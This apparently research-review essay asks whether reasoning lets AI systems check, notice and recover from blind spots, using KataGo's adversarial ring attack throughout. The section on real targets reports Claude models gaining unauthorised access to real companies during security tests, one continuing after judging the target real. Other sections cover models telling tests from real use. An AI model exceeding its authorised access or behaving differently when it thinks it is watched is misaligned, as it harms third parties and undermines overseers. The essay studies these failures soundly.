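Depths like these occur in the ring attack. In one of Pelrine's wins by hand, the ring could no longer escape after move 189, but it still had several liberties, and Pelrine didn't capture it until move 237.

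Counting liberties is an independent check because it doesn't rely on the faculty that made the original judgement. A player's feeling that a group is safe comes from experience with thousands of similar-looking groups, while the count comes from the position and a rule the player can prove. If the feeling is wrong about an unusual shape, there is no particular reason for the count to be wrong too. Reading ahead with the same network that made the judgement is not an independent check until the reading reaches a capture or the end of the game.

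The same gap appears in a position that Wang and colleagues built by hand. Black has several separate groups that together surround a large white group, and wins by connecting any two black groups that White plays between. Human players find this easy, but when KataGo plays both sides, Black loses 40% of the time. The researchers suspect that the strategy, although simple, requires a correct answer to every threat over a long series of moves. A person who understands the strategy doesn't need to work out each answer from scratch.

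### When a check is not enough

An independent check can still be wrong. To stop the passing trick, the researchers barred KataGo from passing until its only remaining moves were inside territory it could not possibly lose. The passing adversary then lost every game. But the rule failed in a seki, a standoff in which whoever moves first loses stones. In one example, KataGo would have won by 8.5 points if it had passed, but the rule forced it to move and it lost by 25.5. Another adversary learned to set up such standoffs, and it could beat KataGo only when the rule was in place.

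A check also has to affect the decision. KataGo already had a hand-written routine that counts liberties and feeds the counts to the network as inputs. This reduced some other capturing mistakes but didn't prevent the ring blunders. The counts are one input among many, and the network learned how much weight to give them, whereas a person can let a count overrule the feeling that a group is safe.

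People can use such checks on these positions. Tseng and colleagues call a system human-robust if nobody who knew the whole outcome could pick a moment at which a human of ordinary skill, taking over without hindsight, would reliably do better. This definition suits the first premise because someone else chooses the moment and the human only has to work out the answer. The researchers estimate that even amateurs would find a defence against their attacks virtually every time. Against a ring attack, they can capture the adversary's small group inside the ring, which has few liberties and cannot escape.

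### Would a reasoning model have an independent check?

A language model that reasons before answering could in principle check a ring by counting the liberties in its written reasoning, applying the rules move by move, or writing and running a short program.

When a model counts a group's liberties in writing, the same network produces every step, so the check is only partly independent. But each step only requires judging whether a neighbouring point is empty and whether it is already on the list, which is much simpler than judging whether the group is safe. A network could be wrong about rings in general and still get every step right.

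Some language models seem to fail even at such small questions. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* tested a fine-tuned version of LoGos, a language model trained to recommend and explain Go moves. An atari is a move that leaves an opposing group with a single liberty. The researchers built 1,000 pairs of boards that differ in the location of one stone, so that the same move gives atari on one board but not the other. The fine-tuned model labelled the move correctly on both boards in only 14.6% of pairs, and in 58.1% it called the move atari both times. On moves that did give atari, its accuracy fell from 69.8% for groups of two stones to 58.0% for groups of five or more, and the rings in the attack are much larger than five stones.

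LoGos's labels were also correlated with its choice of move. When the move was bad and did not give atari, and LoGos had a clear preference, it favoured the move in 90.8% of cases if it had labelled it atari and in half of cases if it had not. Those clear cases were at most about a tenth of the total, and the researchers did not test whether the label caused the preference. If it did, the check would do harm, because a false label would reinforce a bad move. LoGos has only about 7 billion parameters, and the test asked it for labels and win rates, so the result is weak evidence about large models that reason at length. The researchers suggest combining such models with explicit board computation and search.

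Models can learn to apply the rules much more reliably than this. *Empowering LLMs in Decision Games through Algorithmic Data Synthesis* (2025) trained a language model to predict the board after a move, including any captures, with close to perfect accuracy. The researchers nonetheless judged Go poorly suited to language models and tested theirs only on such limited tasks. Even small error rates would also compound when a model reads out a long race. A model that updates the board correctly 99% of the time would get through 40 moves without a mistake only about 67% of the time ($0.99^{40} \approx 0.67$), compared with about 96% for a model that is correct 99.9% of the time.

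*TsuGO* tested larger reasoning models on a broader set of 600 life-and-death problems at three levels of difficulty. Kimi-K2.5, the strongest open model, solved 52% of the easy problems when given four moves to choose from (guessing would give 25%) and 27.8% when it had to find the move itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 80% of the easy problems with four options but only 19% of the hard ones without options. Longer reasoning did not necessarily improve search, and most models' search looked more like that of a program with no neural network to guide it than like KataGo's. The benchmark includes only problems confined to a small area of the board, so it is unlikely to include large rings. It also tests reasoning in text, and a model that can run code may do much better.

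Code would give the strongest check, because the network's judgement no longer affects the result once the program is running. A short program could start from one stone of the group, add every neighbouring stone of the same colour that isn't already on its list, and repeat until there are none left to add. It would then count each empty point next to those stones once. It would handle a ring correctly because it skips stones it has already listed, which is the bookkeeping that Wu suspects KataGo's network lacks. The program would also take almost no compute compared with a billion visits.

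The model would still have to copy the board into the program correctly and interpret the result. A count is enough to decide a simple race, but many real races involve shared liberties, eyes, or surrounding stones that the trapped side can capture first. For these, the model could combine the count with a search that follows the rules, or pass the position to a program built for such fights. It would also have to decide which groups to count without help from KataGo's win estimate, which stays above 99% for most of a losing game.

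Nobody appears to have published a test of a reasoning model on ring positions, or of one used to check a Go engine's judgements. Such a test would not be difficult to build, because Wang and colleagues already have paired positions with complete and broken rings, as well as many game records. A researcher could ask a model which groups are safe in each position, first without reasoning, then after long reasoning, and then with the ability to run code. If the model misjudged the complete rings at first and got them right with code, that would be direct evidence for the first premise in the domain where the exploit was found.

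## Noticing that a situation is unfamiliar or hostile

A program that can count liberties correctly will still lose its ring if nothing prompts it to count. The second premise of the argument from reasoning is that the system will notice when its first judgement needs checking. How plausible this is depends on what the system has to notice.

### Unusual, hostile or simply wrong

A system might notice:

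- that an input is unusual, meaning unlike what it normally handles;
- that someone is trying to mislead it;
- that its own answer is unreliable.

Unfamiliarity, hostility and error can each occur without the other two. A question in a rare dialect is unfamiliar but may be harmless and easy to answer. A well-made fraudulent invoice is hostile but looks like any other invoice. Someone who has misspelled a common word for years is wrong about something familiar, though nobody is trying to fool them.

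In the ring attack, KataGo needed to notice that its own answer was unreliable, and the other two signs would not have helped much. Large rings are rare, but most Go games reach a position that nobody has played before after a few dozen moves, so an alarm for new positions would go off constantly. An alarm based on resemblance to familiar positions might be better, but the paired positions that Wang and colleagues built, with and without a complete ring, are so alike that most measures of resemblance would rate them as equally familiar. Someone could write an alarm for rings only after learning that rings are the problem.

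The shapes inside the ring vary from one attack to another, but Tseng and colleagues consider all of them easy for a human to handle.

The adversary opened badly and left hopeless stones around the board, which could have suggested hostility. But novices do this too, and KataGo was right to expect an easy win against one. A more suspicious player might have wondered whether the weakness was deliberate, and would still have had to work out which of their own judgements the opponent was exploiting.

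KataGo remained confident of winning until just before the capture. Good calibration would not have prevented this. A forecaster is well calibrated if events it considers 99% likely happen 99% of the time. Suppose a program gives itself a 99% chance of winning in each of 100,000 games and wins 99,000 of them. It is perfectly calibrated on those games, but the 1,000 it lost could be all the games in which its opponent built a ring. An opponent who could build a ring in every game would then beat it every time.

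A system that checks too often can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 inputs are hostile, and an alarm catches 90% of those but also goes off for 1% of the harmless ones. It then raises 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only about one in twelve is correct. A system that stopped at each alarm would interrupt a lot of ordinary work, and one that learned to ignore them would miss the hostile inputs again. Any measurement of how well a system notices such inputs therefore needs to include its false alarm rate as well as its detection rate.

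### Is noticing easier than answering?

Someone who believes the second premise might say that noticing a problem is much easier than solving it, so a system that can't judge a ring could at least notice that something is wrong and ask for help. Researchers on image classifiers had a similar hope. When they couldn't get classifiers to label altered images correctly, many tried to build detectors that would reject those images instead.

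Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a good detector could be turned into a good classifier. He defines a detector as a classifier that can also reject an image. The detector is robust on an ordinary image $x$ with correct label $y$, up to distance $\varepsilon$, if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every altered image within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$, either outputs $y$ or rejects the image. Rejecting an unaltered image counts as an error, so a detector can't succeed by rejecting everything.

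From such a detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects and is robust up to half the distance. An attacker takes $x$ and produces an altered image $\hat{x}$ no more than $\varepsilon/2$ away. The classifier works as follows:

1. It runs the detector on $\hat{x}$. If the detector gives a label, the classifier returns it. The label must be correct, because $\hat{x}$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$.
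2. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the classifier searches all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts. Call it $x'$. The search must succeed, because $x$ itself is within that distance and the detector accepts it.
3. The classifier returns the detector's label for $x'$.

This label must also be correct, because $x'$ cannot be far from the original image:

$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat{x}) + d(\hat{x},x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

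A robust detector either rejects an image within that distance or labels it correctly. It did not reject $x'$, so its label for $x'$ is correct. If the detector is robust on all but a share $\beta$ of ordinary images, the new classifier fails on at most the same share. The idea resembles the standard result that an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

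Conversely, one can turn a classifier that is robust up to $\varepsilon/2$ into a detector for attacks up to $\varepsilon$ by rejecting any image within $\varepsilon/2$ of another image that the classifier labels differently. The detector raises false alarms on ordinary images where the classifier isn't robust.

Tramèr used the result to check published claims. One detector supposedly resisted alterations of a certain size on 75% of images. That implied a classifier could label 75% of images correctly under alterations half as large, but the best known classifier managed only 30%. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed. Most of their developers had not tested them against adaptive attacks. An earlier survey, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), examined ten detectors and found that many missed altered images even when the attacker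 knew nothing about the detector.

The theorem concerns the worst image an attacker could choose, so a detector might still catch most attacks that people actually use. Detection also has the advantage of working at twice the distance. The constructed classifier is too slow to be practical because it has to search every image near the one it receives, so someone could find a fast detector without finding a fast classifier.

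Tramèr doubts that this last gap helps much. Nobody knew how to use extra computation to make a classifier robust, and the evidence suggested that researchers lacked training data more than computing power. Someone who trusts reasoning models would dispute this, because a model that thinks for longer before it answers spends extra computation when it receives an input, as his slow classifier does. His evidence came from image classifiers that couldn't reason, so it doesn't settle whether reasoning is a better use of the computation.

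The proof also needs a measure of distance, and it is useful only if small changes leave the right answer the same. That is a reasonable assumption for faint static on a photograph, but one stone can decide a game of Go, and one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Tramèr notes that his result doesn't even cover stickers placed on images, because the usual measure of a sticker's size is not a proper distance. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that noticing a ring is as hard as judging one, but it does undermine the general assumption that noticing must be easier.

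### Questions that have no answer

Experiments on language models can test noticing more directly. A simple method is to ask a question that cannot be answered, such as how much medicine to give a dog when the prescription is per kilogram and the dog's weight is missing. A good response would point out the missing weight. This should be easier than noticing a blind spot, because the question isn't designed to deceive and the evidence of a problem is in the text.

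*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets, including questions that have no known answer, rest on a false assumption, leave out essential information or depend on recent events. The researchers tested 20 language models on them and used another model to judge whether each response declined to give a definite answer. The judge was right on 88% of a hand-labelled sample.

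Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than small ones. To isolate the effect of reasoning training, the researchers compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from. Abstention dropped by 24% on average, although the reasoning models answered more of the answerable questions correctly. The drop occurred even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training usually helps most.

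The researchers also varied how long the reasoning models could think, from 512 to 4,096 tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes). With more thinking, the models answered answerable questions more accurately, but they abstained on unanswerable ones about as often or less often, depending on the dataset. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect abstention didn't improve because the models' training rewarded definite, checkable answers. In one open model, abstention improved on most kinds of question in earlier training stages, then fell after the stage that used such rewards.

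Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, examined where the failure occurs. They removed a necessary fact from mathematics problems so that the problems no longer had a single answer. They also wrote formulas with undefined variables. When asked for the value of *a* and given no other information, DeepSeek R1 reasoned for several minutes and answered 2.

The researchers then split each model's reasoning into steps and checked whether any step questioned whether the problem could be solved. The results below come from 582 primary-school word problems, each with a fact removed, and the last column gives the false alarm rate on the original problems.

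| Reasoning model | Voiced doubt while reasoning | Declined to answer | Declined a complete problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 95.5% | 16.5% | 0.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, trained on R1's reasoning | 83.3% | 24.6% | 0.2% |
| s1.1 32B | 100% | 16.0% | 0.2% |

The models voiced doubt early, within the first four steps on average. All the reasoning models in this analysis voiced doubt on every formula, yet QwQ-32B never declined to answer one. Models without reasoning training declined to answer between 44% and 55% of the incomplete word problems. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, declined 56%, so reasoning models are not necessarily worse.

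These results are better for the second premise than the abstention rates suggest, because the models usually noticed that something was wrong but didn't act on it, which is a problem with recovery. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but often leave this out of their answers.

Doubt would be a much less useful warning if the models also voiced it about sound questions. Fan and colleagues analyzed doubt only on incomplete problems, but their word counts offer some evidence. R1 used words such as "perhaps" and "maybe" about 45 times per response on incomplete problems and about 4 times on complete ones, so its hesitation did track the missing fact. Kirichenko and colleagues' results are less encouraging, because when their judge read the reasoning as well as the final answer, it found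 more doubt about answerable questions as well as unanswerable ones. This problem was worst for models such as s1, whose training encourages constant self-criticism. An instruction describing when not to answer raised abstention without many more false alarms, but someone has to know in advance which situations to describe.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well decline more often. The more lasting limitation is that a missing fact leaves a visible gap, whereas KataGo had all the information it needed when it misjudged a ring and used it wrongly.

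### Telling a test from real use

A second group of experiments comes closest to measuring whether models notice that someone has staged a situation to see what they will do. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. It matters because developers test models in artificial scenarios, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts of models at work came from a test. Of these, 413 came from tests and 333 from real use. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest, and newer models did better than older ones from the same company. Li and colleagues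 report that Needham and colleagues, using an earlier benchmark, had found scores up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts in which models carried out tasks with tools.

A score like this can be high despite many false alarms, because it depends only on how the transcripts rank against each other. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues had six models judge real coding sessions produced by the same six models. On average, the judges labelled these sessions as tests about half the time. The rate was 41% for sessions produced by Claude Opus 4.5, 53% for GPT models and 60% for Gemini models, regardless of which model was judging. The model that produced a session accounted for about 11% of the variation in the ratings, mostly because of its style. So the judges were partly responding to how a transcript was written, which is weak evidence of whether the situation was real.

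The researchers also asked each model a direct question about a finished transcript. Using a fixed set of questions lowered some models' scores by up to 0.08 compared with choosing questions for each model. A model in the middle of a task gets no such question, so *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, measures prompted awareness separately from unprompted awareness, where a model mentions without being asked that it may be in a test.

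Models vary widely in how often they mention, unprompted, that they may be in a test. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic reported that such mentions rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, while models that don't write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained simple classifiers on language models' internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. The classifiers could separate test prompts from real conversations in every model, but judges found no mention of a test in more than 93.9% of responses. The models may recognise tests without saying so, or the classifiers may have relied on differences between the two sets of text that have nothing to do with testing.

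*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a language model called Beam said it was in a test during safety tests and during real traffic. It did so about equally often in both, except in a test of jailbreaks. The developers warn that a model may recognise a test without saying so.

Recognising a test also differs from recognising a trap. Researchers at the AI Security Institute point out that many of the dangers they test for arise only in high-stakes tasks that nobody yet gives to models. A model can therefore guess from the task alone that it is being tested. An attacker, however, can hide a trap inside an ordinary task, which gives the model no such clue.

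### Noticing a change in one's own state

Noticing that one's own answer is unreliable, the third kind of noticing, seems to need some access to one's own workings. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested for such access by changing a model's activations while it ran. To find the pattern for a word, he recorded the activations when the model was about to discuss that word and subtracted the average for other words. He told the model that he might inject a "thought", added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything and what the thought was about.

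A trial counted as a success only if the model said it noticed an injected concept before mentioning that concept, and then named it correctly. This ensured that the model had not simply read the injected word in its own output. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the most favourable layer and injection strength. In the other trials it often denied noticing anything, sometimes while using the injected word in its answer.

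The production models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, though their true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. Variants trained to refuse less sometimes had high false alarm rates, as did models trained only to predict text. So whether a model reports its state reliably seems to depend heavily on its training.

The wording of the question also matters. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the experiment, Opus 4.1 said yes in 20% of cases with no injection and 42% with one. Only 2 of 50 answers to the injections suggested that it had identified anything. This question is closer to ordinary use, where nobody warns the model that a blind spot may be coming. By contrast, the prompt printed in a follow-up, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), states that half of the trials will contain an injection.

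Other researchers dispute whether answers of this kind reflect introspection. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) asked for a plain yes or no and found that strong injections made the model more likely to say yes to any question, which made it seem good at detecting them. In small open models, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) measured the same shift towards yes on factual questions whose correct answer was no. Lindsey had checked for this in Opus 4.1 with unrelated questions and found no increase in yes answers, and the IFT paper accepts that large models may not have the problem.

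*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) falls between these positions. It repeated the experiment on two open models, Qwen and Llama, with 821 concepts. Both detected many injections and raised no false alarms in 80 control trials, but they often named the wrong concept. If that holds generally, a model may be able to detect that something is wrong without being able to identify what, which would make recovery harder.

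Detecting an injection also probably wouldn't help with a blind spot. An injection can be detected because it disturbs the model's normal processing, but KataGo's network is working normally when it rates a doomed ring as safe. A system could detect every interference with its activations and still have no sign that the answers it gives without interference are wrong.

### When the target was real

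In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that some of them had failed to recognise that a situation was real, or had recognised it and carried on. OpenAI had just reported that its models had left a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In each run, the model had to find hidden data in a fictional company's network. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) also reported.

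Kumari, in *Anthropic says its AI models breached three companies during security tests*, writes that the incidents involved six runs. The models differed in what they made of the evidence:

- Claude Opus 4.7 was involved in four runs. In two of them, its reasoning acknowledged that the target appeared genuine but concluded that it must still be part of the exercise. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026), Anthropic called this the only case in which a model continued after determining that it was probably in a real environment.
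- An internal research model stopped once it recognised that it had reached a real system, as Financial Express' *How Anthropic’s Claude AI ‘gained unauthorised access’ to 3 organisations* reports.

Mythos 5 was responsible for the remaining incident. Anthropic concluded that in most cases the models were mistaken about whether the environment was real.

The research model did what the second and third premises require, but only after it had gained access. Opus 4.7 shows the difficulty more clearly. It noticed evidence that the target was real, then explained that evidence in a way that fit what it had been told. The inference was understandable, since the instructions came from a normally reliable source and test designers do sometimes include realistic material. Nobody was trying to mislead the model, but an attacker who could plant a similar false belief would have a simple way to make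 a model explain away whatever it noticed.

These cases can't be used to calculate a detection rate, because the review looked for runs in which a model had reached a real organisation's systems. A model that noticed the internet connection earlier and left it alone would not appear among the incidents. The account also relies on Anthropic's own reading of its models' reasoning. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to Anthropic's request for an independent investigation, with access to the transcripts.

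People were also slow to notice. The earliest incidents happened in April, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the partner that ran the exercises, knew about the internet connection until Anthropic found it through additional monitoring in July.

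## Recovering once something is known to be wrong

The third premise is that a system that has noticed a problem will recover from it. On Fan and colleagues' incomplete maths problems, reasoning models usually voiced doubt and then answered anyway, which suggests that noticing a problem doesn't guarantee recovery. But those problems had no right answer. Other experiments use problems that a model can usually solve, put the model on the wrong track, and measure how often it recovers.

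### Spotting a bad line of thought and leaving it

In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured both abilities with the same material. In the identification test, a model read a problem and a piece of reasoning and judged whether the reasoning helped to solve the problem. In the recovery test, the researchers placed that reasoning at the start of the model's own, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue to an answer. A model that always recovered would do at least as well as it did without the inserted reasoning.

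They used four kinds of unhelpful reasoning:

- Rambling reasoning consists of filler such as "let me think this through" and contains nothing about the problem. The researchers wrote 15 examples by hand.
- Irrelevant reasoning solves a completely different problem, for instance one about photosynthesis when the question is about a polynomial.
- Misdirecting reasoning solves a slightly altered version of the problem. In one example the question asks for $p(8)$ and the reasoning works out $p(6)$ for a similar polynomial.
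- Incorrect reasoning tackles the right problem and reaches a wrong answer. The researchers collected these attempts from a small model that makes many mistakes.

They also shortened some of the irrelevant and misdirecting examples to their first 10%, 33% or 66%. The 2,064 problems came from five datasets: AIME 24 and MATH-500 (mathematics), ARC Challenge and GPQA Diamond (science), and HumanEval (programming). The main models were five sizes of R1-Distill, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, which learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek R1.

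| Reasoning placed in the model's own | Identifying it as unhelpful | Solving the problem after it |
|---|---|---|
| Rambling | Easiest | Accuracy falls, but less than for the worst kinds |
| Irrelevant | Nearly perfect for large models | Among the largest falls |
| Misdirecting | Harder, especially at full length | Among the largest falls at full length |
| Incorrect | By far the hardest | Among the largest falls |

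Without interference, every model solved more than 70% of the problems on average. In the worst case, an injected thought cut a model's accuracy by 92%, which would take it from 75 problems solved out of 100 to 6. The gap between recognising bad reasoning and recovering from it was clearest with irrelevant reasoning, which the large models almost always recognised when asked but still followed when it appeared in their own reasoning.

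Part of this gap may still be a failure to notice the error. In the identification test, the model was asked directly whether the reasoning had solved a different problem, which told it what to look for. The recovery test included no such question. Yang and colleagues read 30 failures of the 70-billion-parameter model after short irrelevant thoughts were injected. In 28, it continued in the style of the injected text. In 29, it stopped at least once to re-examine its work, but it only checked steps within the irrelevant problem and never identified that problem as the wrong one. Of 30 successes, the model identified the error while reasoning in 16, worked the problem out again in its final response in 9, and guessed correctly in 5.

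Larger models were sometimes worse at recovering. When given an irrelevant thought cut to 10% of its length, the smallest R1-Distill model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest, although the largest was better at solving problems and at identifying bad reasoning. Two other model families, s1.1 and EXAONE Deep, showed similar trends. When the irrelevant thoughts were complete, model size made little difference.

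Prompting the models to reconsider gave limited help. Telling them to look for mistakes in earlier thoughts changed accuracy by −5 to +2 percentage points. Appending "But wait, let me think again" to the injected text worked better, raising accuracy by 15 to 34 points after incorrect and full misdirecting thoughts and by 2 to 13 points otherwise. But after those two kinds of thought, the models still reached at most about half of their accuracy without interference.

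In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) ran a similar test on 15 open models. They interrupted each model's reasoning with the opening of its reasoning on another question, using only problems that every model had solved in all eight attempts. On average, the models still solved 74.9% of the maths problems and 59.1% of the coding problems, but recovery varied widely between models. AM-Thinking-32B had the best maths benchmark score, 82.6%, but recovered only 33.4% of the time, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B scored 59.9% and recovered 98.4% of the time.

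Model size probably isn't the cause of poor recovery, since Li and Goyal found no steady decline with size in the R1-Distill models they tested. Training seems to matter more. A model trained to imitate another model's solutions inherited its teacher's weakness at recovering, even when all the solutions it imitated were correct. These mixed results are a reason not to assume that recovery will improve with general ability, though some models already recover well.

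### From 2023 to models trained to correct themselves

In 2023 the evidence against unaided self-correction was strong. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer questions, review their answers and answer again. On GSM8K, which consists of primary-school word problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. On commonsense questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. Earlier studies had reported gains, but they used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising. Without that help, GPT-3.5 changed right answers on GSM8K to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

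A review can therefore do harm as well as good. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, separates the two effects. Let $A$ be the share of first answers that are right, $R$ the share of wrong answers that the review repairs, and $H$ the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = (1-A)\,R - A\,H$$

On GSM8K, a 14-billion-parameter R1-Distill model repaired 48.1% of its wrong answers and spoiled 4.2% of its right ones. This raised its accuracy by 6.5 points, from about 80%. At the same rates, a model that began with more than about 92% right would lose accuracy, because its few repairs would not make up for the right answers it spoiled. This is a problem for the third premise, because a system with a hidden blind spot usually does very well elsewhere. Reviewing every answer to catch the rare wrong one could make such a system less accurate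 overall.

Zhang tested 29 open models on three tasks, and a second pass lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task. Stronger instructions to change the answer added more new errors than repairs. In some cases, using a small program to decide when to allow a revision worked much better than revising every answer. On yes-or-no reading questions, Qwen2.5-7B dropped from 80.8% to 72.3% when it revised every answer, but reached 86.0% when the program decided which revisions to allow. Zhang calls the results for these programs exploratory, partly because the surviving records don't establish that every test was independent of the training data.

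Since 2023, developers have trained models specifically to reason, often with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. A model trained this way can learn from solutions in which it made a mistake and recovered, whereas ordinary training examples usually show polished solutions. Li and Goyal found that reinforcement learning considerably improved recovery where further imitation had stopped helping. *BODHI* (2026) tested models in about 2,500 maze positions where they had to undo the last move to proceed, and found that models trained with reinforcement learning were more likely to turn back than those trained by imitation.

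Including mistakes in the training material can help a great deal. In *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), models had to navigate a graph they could not see. Models trained only on successful routes succeeded 3.8% of the time, compared with 76.5% for models also taught to back out of failed routes. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) trained 7- and 14-billion-parameter models to fix their own mistakes and found that this beat training them to imitate correct answers on hard benchmarks, with a lead that grew as the researchers added data. The graph task is artificial, though, and its dead ends are easy to recognise, unlike blind spots.

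Training on reflection may also help mainly by preventing errors. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems. They marked each point where a model reached a possible answer and counted the text after it as reflection. More than 90% of reflections confirmed the previous answer, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection after the first answer used 16.8% to 47.8% of the models' tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

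These percentages understate how well the models correct themselves, because a reflection on a right answer has nothing to fix, and Kang and colleagues did not count corrections a model made before its first answer. Better evidence comes from their training experiment, in which they trained two models on solutions with one reflection or with six, keeping the total amount of text the same. Accuracy was 4.05 points higher with six reflections, but 3.75 of those points came from better first answers and only 0.3 from correcting wrong ones.

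*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) gives a more favourable picture of recovery during reasoning. On tasks that reward step-by-step calculation, reasoning models whose work contained a detected failure still reached the right answer two to three times as often as ordinary models. On the logic questions in LogiQA2, ordinary models recovered more often than reasoning models, doing so in 24.5% of cases. The benefit of reasoning training seems to depend on whether the task lets a model recover in small steps.

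### Other people's mistakes and one's own

A model may fail to correct a mistake because it can't recognize it, or because it could but doesn't check. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tried to separate these explanations by putting the same error (such as "the answer is 3" after a question about 1 + 1) either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. If the model corrects the user but not itself, it has the knowledge and isn't using it.

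Tsui tested 14 open models without reasoning training, on errors ranging from trivial sums to multi-step mathematics. On average, they were 64.5% less likely to reach the right answer when the error seemed to be their own. The gap was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are closed models. Tsui calls this a "self-correction blind spot", although it depends on where an error appears and not on a class of situations. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), which tested nine models including GPT-4o, also links how often a model flags an error to the role the error is attributed to.

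Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the gap by 89.3% without any training. It raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 56.7% to 90.2%, almost matching the 90.8% of its reasoning counterpart, R1. Training a small model on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections cut the gap by 76.0%. The model became better at correcting maths errors even though nearly all the examples were about other subjects, so it probably learned a general habit of checking.

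Reasoning models had little or no gap, which seems to contradict Yang and colleagues. But Tsui's measure compares two accuracies, so a model can score well by doing equally badly in both conditions. For example, on one set of realistic maths errors, the 8-billion-parameter R1-Distill model reached the right answer only 49.1% of the time after the user's error and 48.9% after its own. Yang and colleagues also injected whole lines of thought, which are probably harder to abandon than one wrong step.

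The errors in these tests are artificial, and a model's natural errors are probably harder for it to catch. Tsui collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, then presented them as if the user had made them. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share they knew enough to catch, since a model might also fail to use what it knows when reading someone else's text.

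Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of three R1-Distill models. The reasoning often carried the error through to a wrong conclusion, but the final answer was still correct in 55% to 78% of GSM8K cases. The models had apparently corrected the error without mentioning it. The researchers checked that the models had not memorised the answers, and the effect persisted when they hid the question so that the models could not solve it again.

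This silent recovery was much rarer on ordinary problems with no inserted error. The 8-billion-parameter model reached a wrong conclusion in its reasoning on 17.5% of GSM8K problems. It still gave the right final answer on only 1.9% of all problems, or about one in nine of those cases. The larger models did no better. This is partly a selection effect, because any error that the model caught while reasoning no longer counts as a wrong conclusion. But the same selection applies to blind spots, which are the errors that survive a system's ordinary checking. Recovery from inserted errors is therefore a poor guide to how a model would handle a blind spot, and the low recovery rate on natural errors gives little reason for optimism.

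An experiment on open-ended work comes closer to the third premise because the models learned that something was wrong. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write trick questions with a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, without copying published examples. Whenever a question failed, the model had to explain the failure, write itself advice and try again. The average share of valid questions rose from 23.0% to 44.1%, but among 120 failures sorted by type, the second attempt repeated the same type in 97. Reasoning models had no advantage over the others.

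Weatherhead and colleagues think most of the improvement came from chance, since a model that tries again will sometimes produce a valid question. Other language models scored the questions and agreed only moderately with human judges, so some questions marked as failures may have been valid. Still, the rules were explicit and the models were told which questions had failed, so a model that could use its own diagnosis should have repeated its mistakes less often.

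### Evidence from newer models

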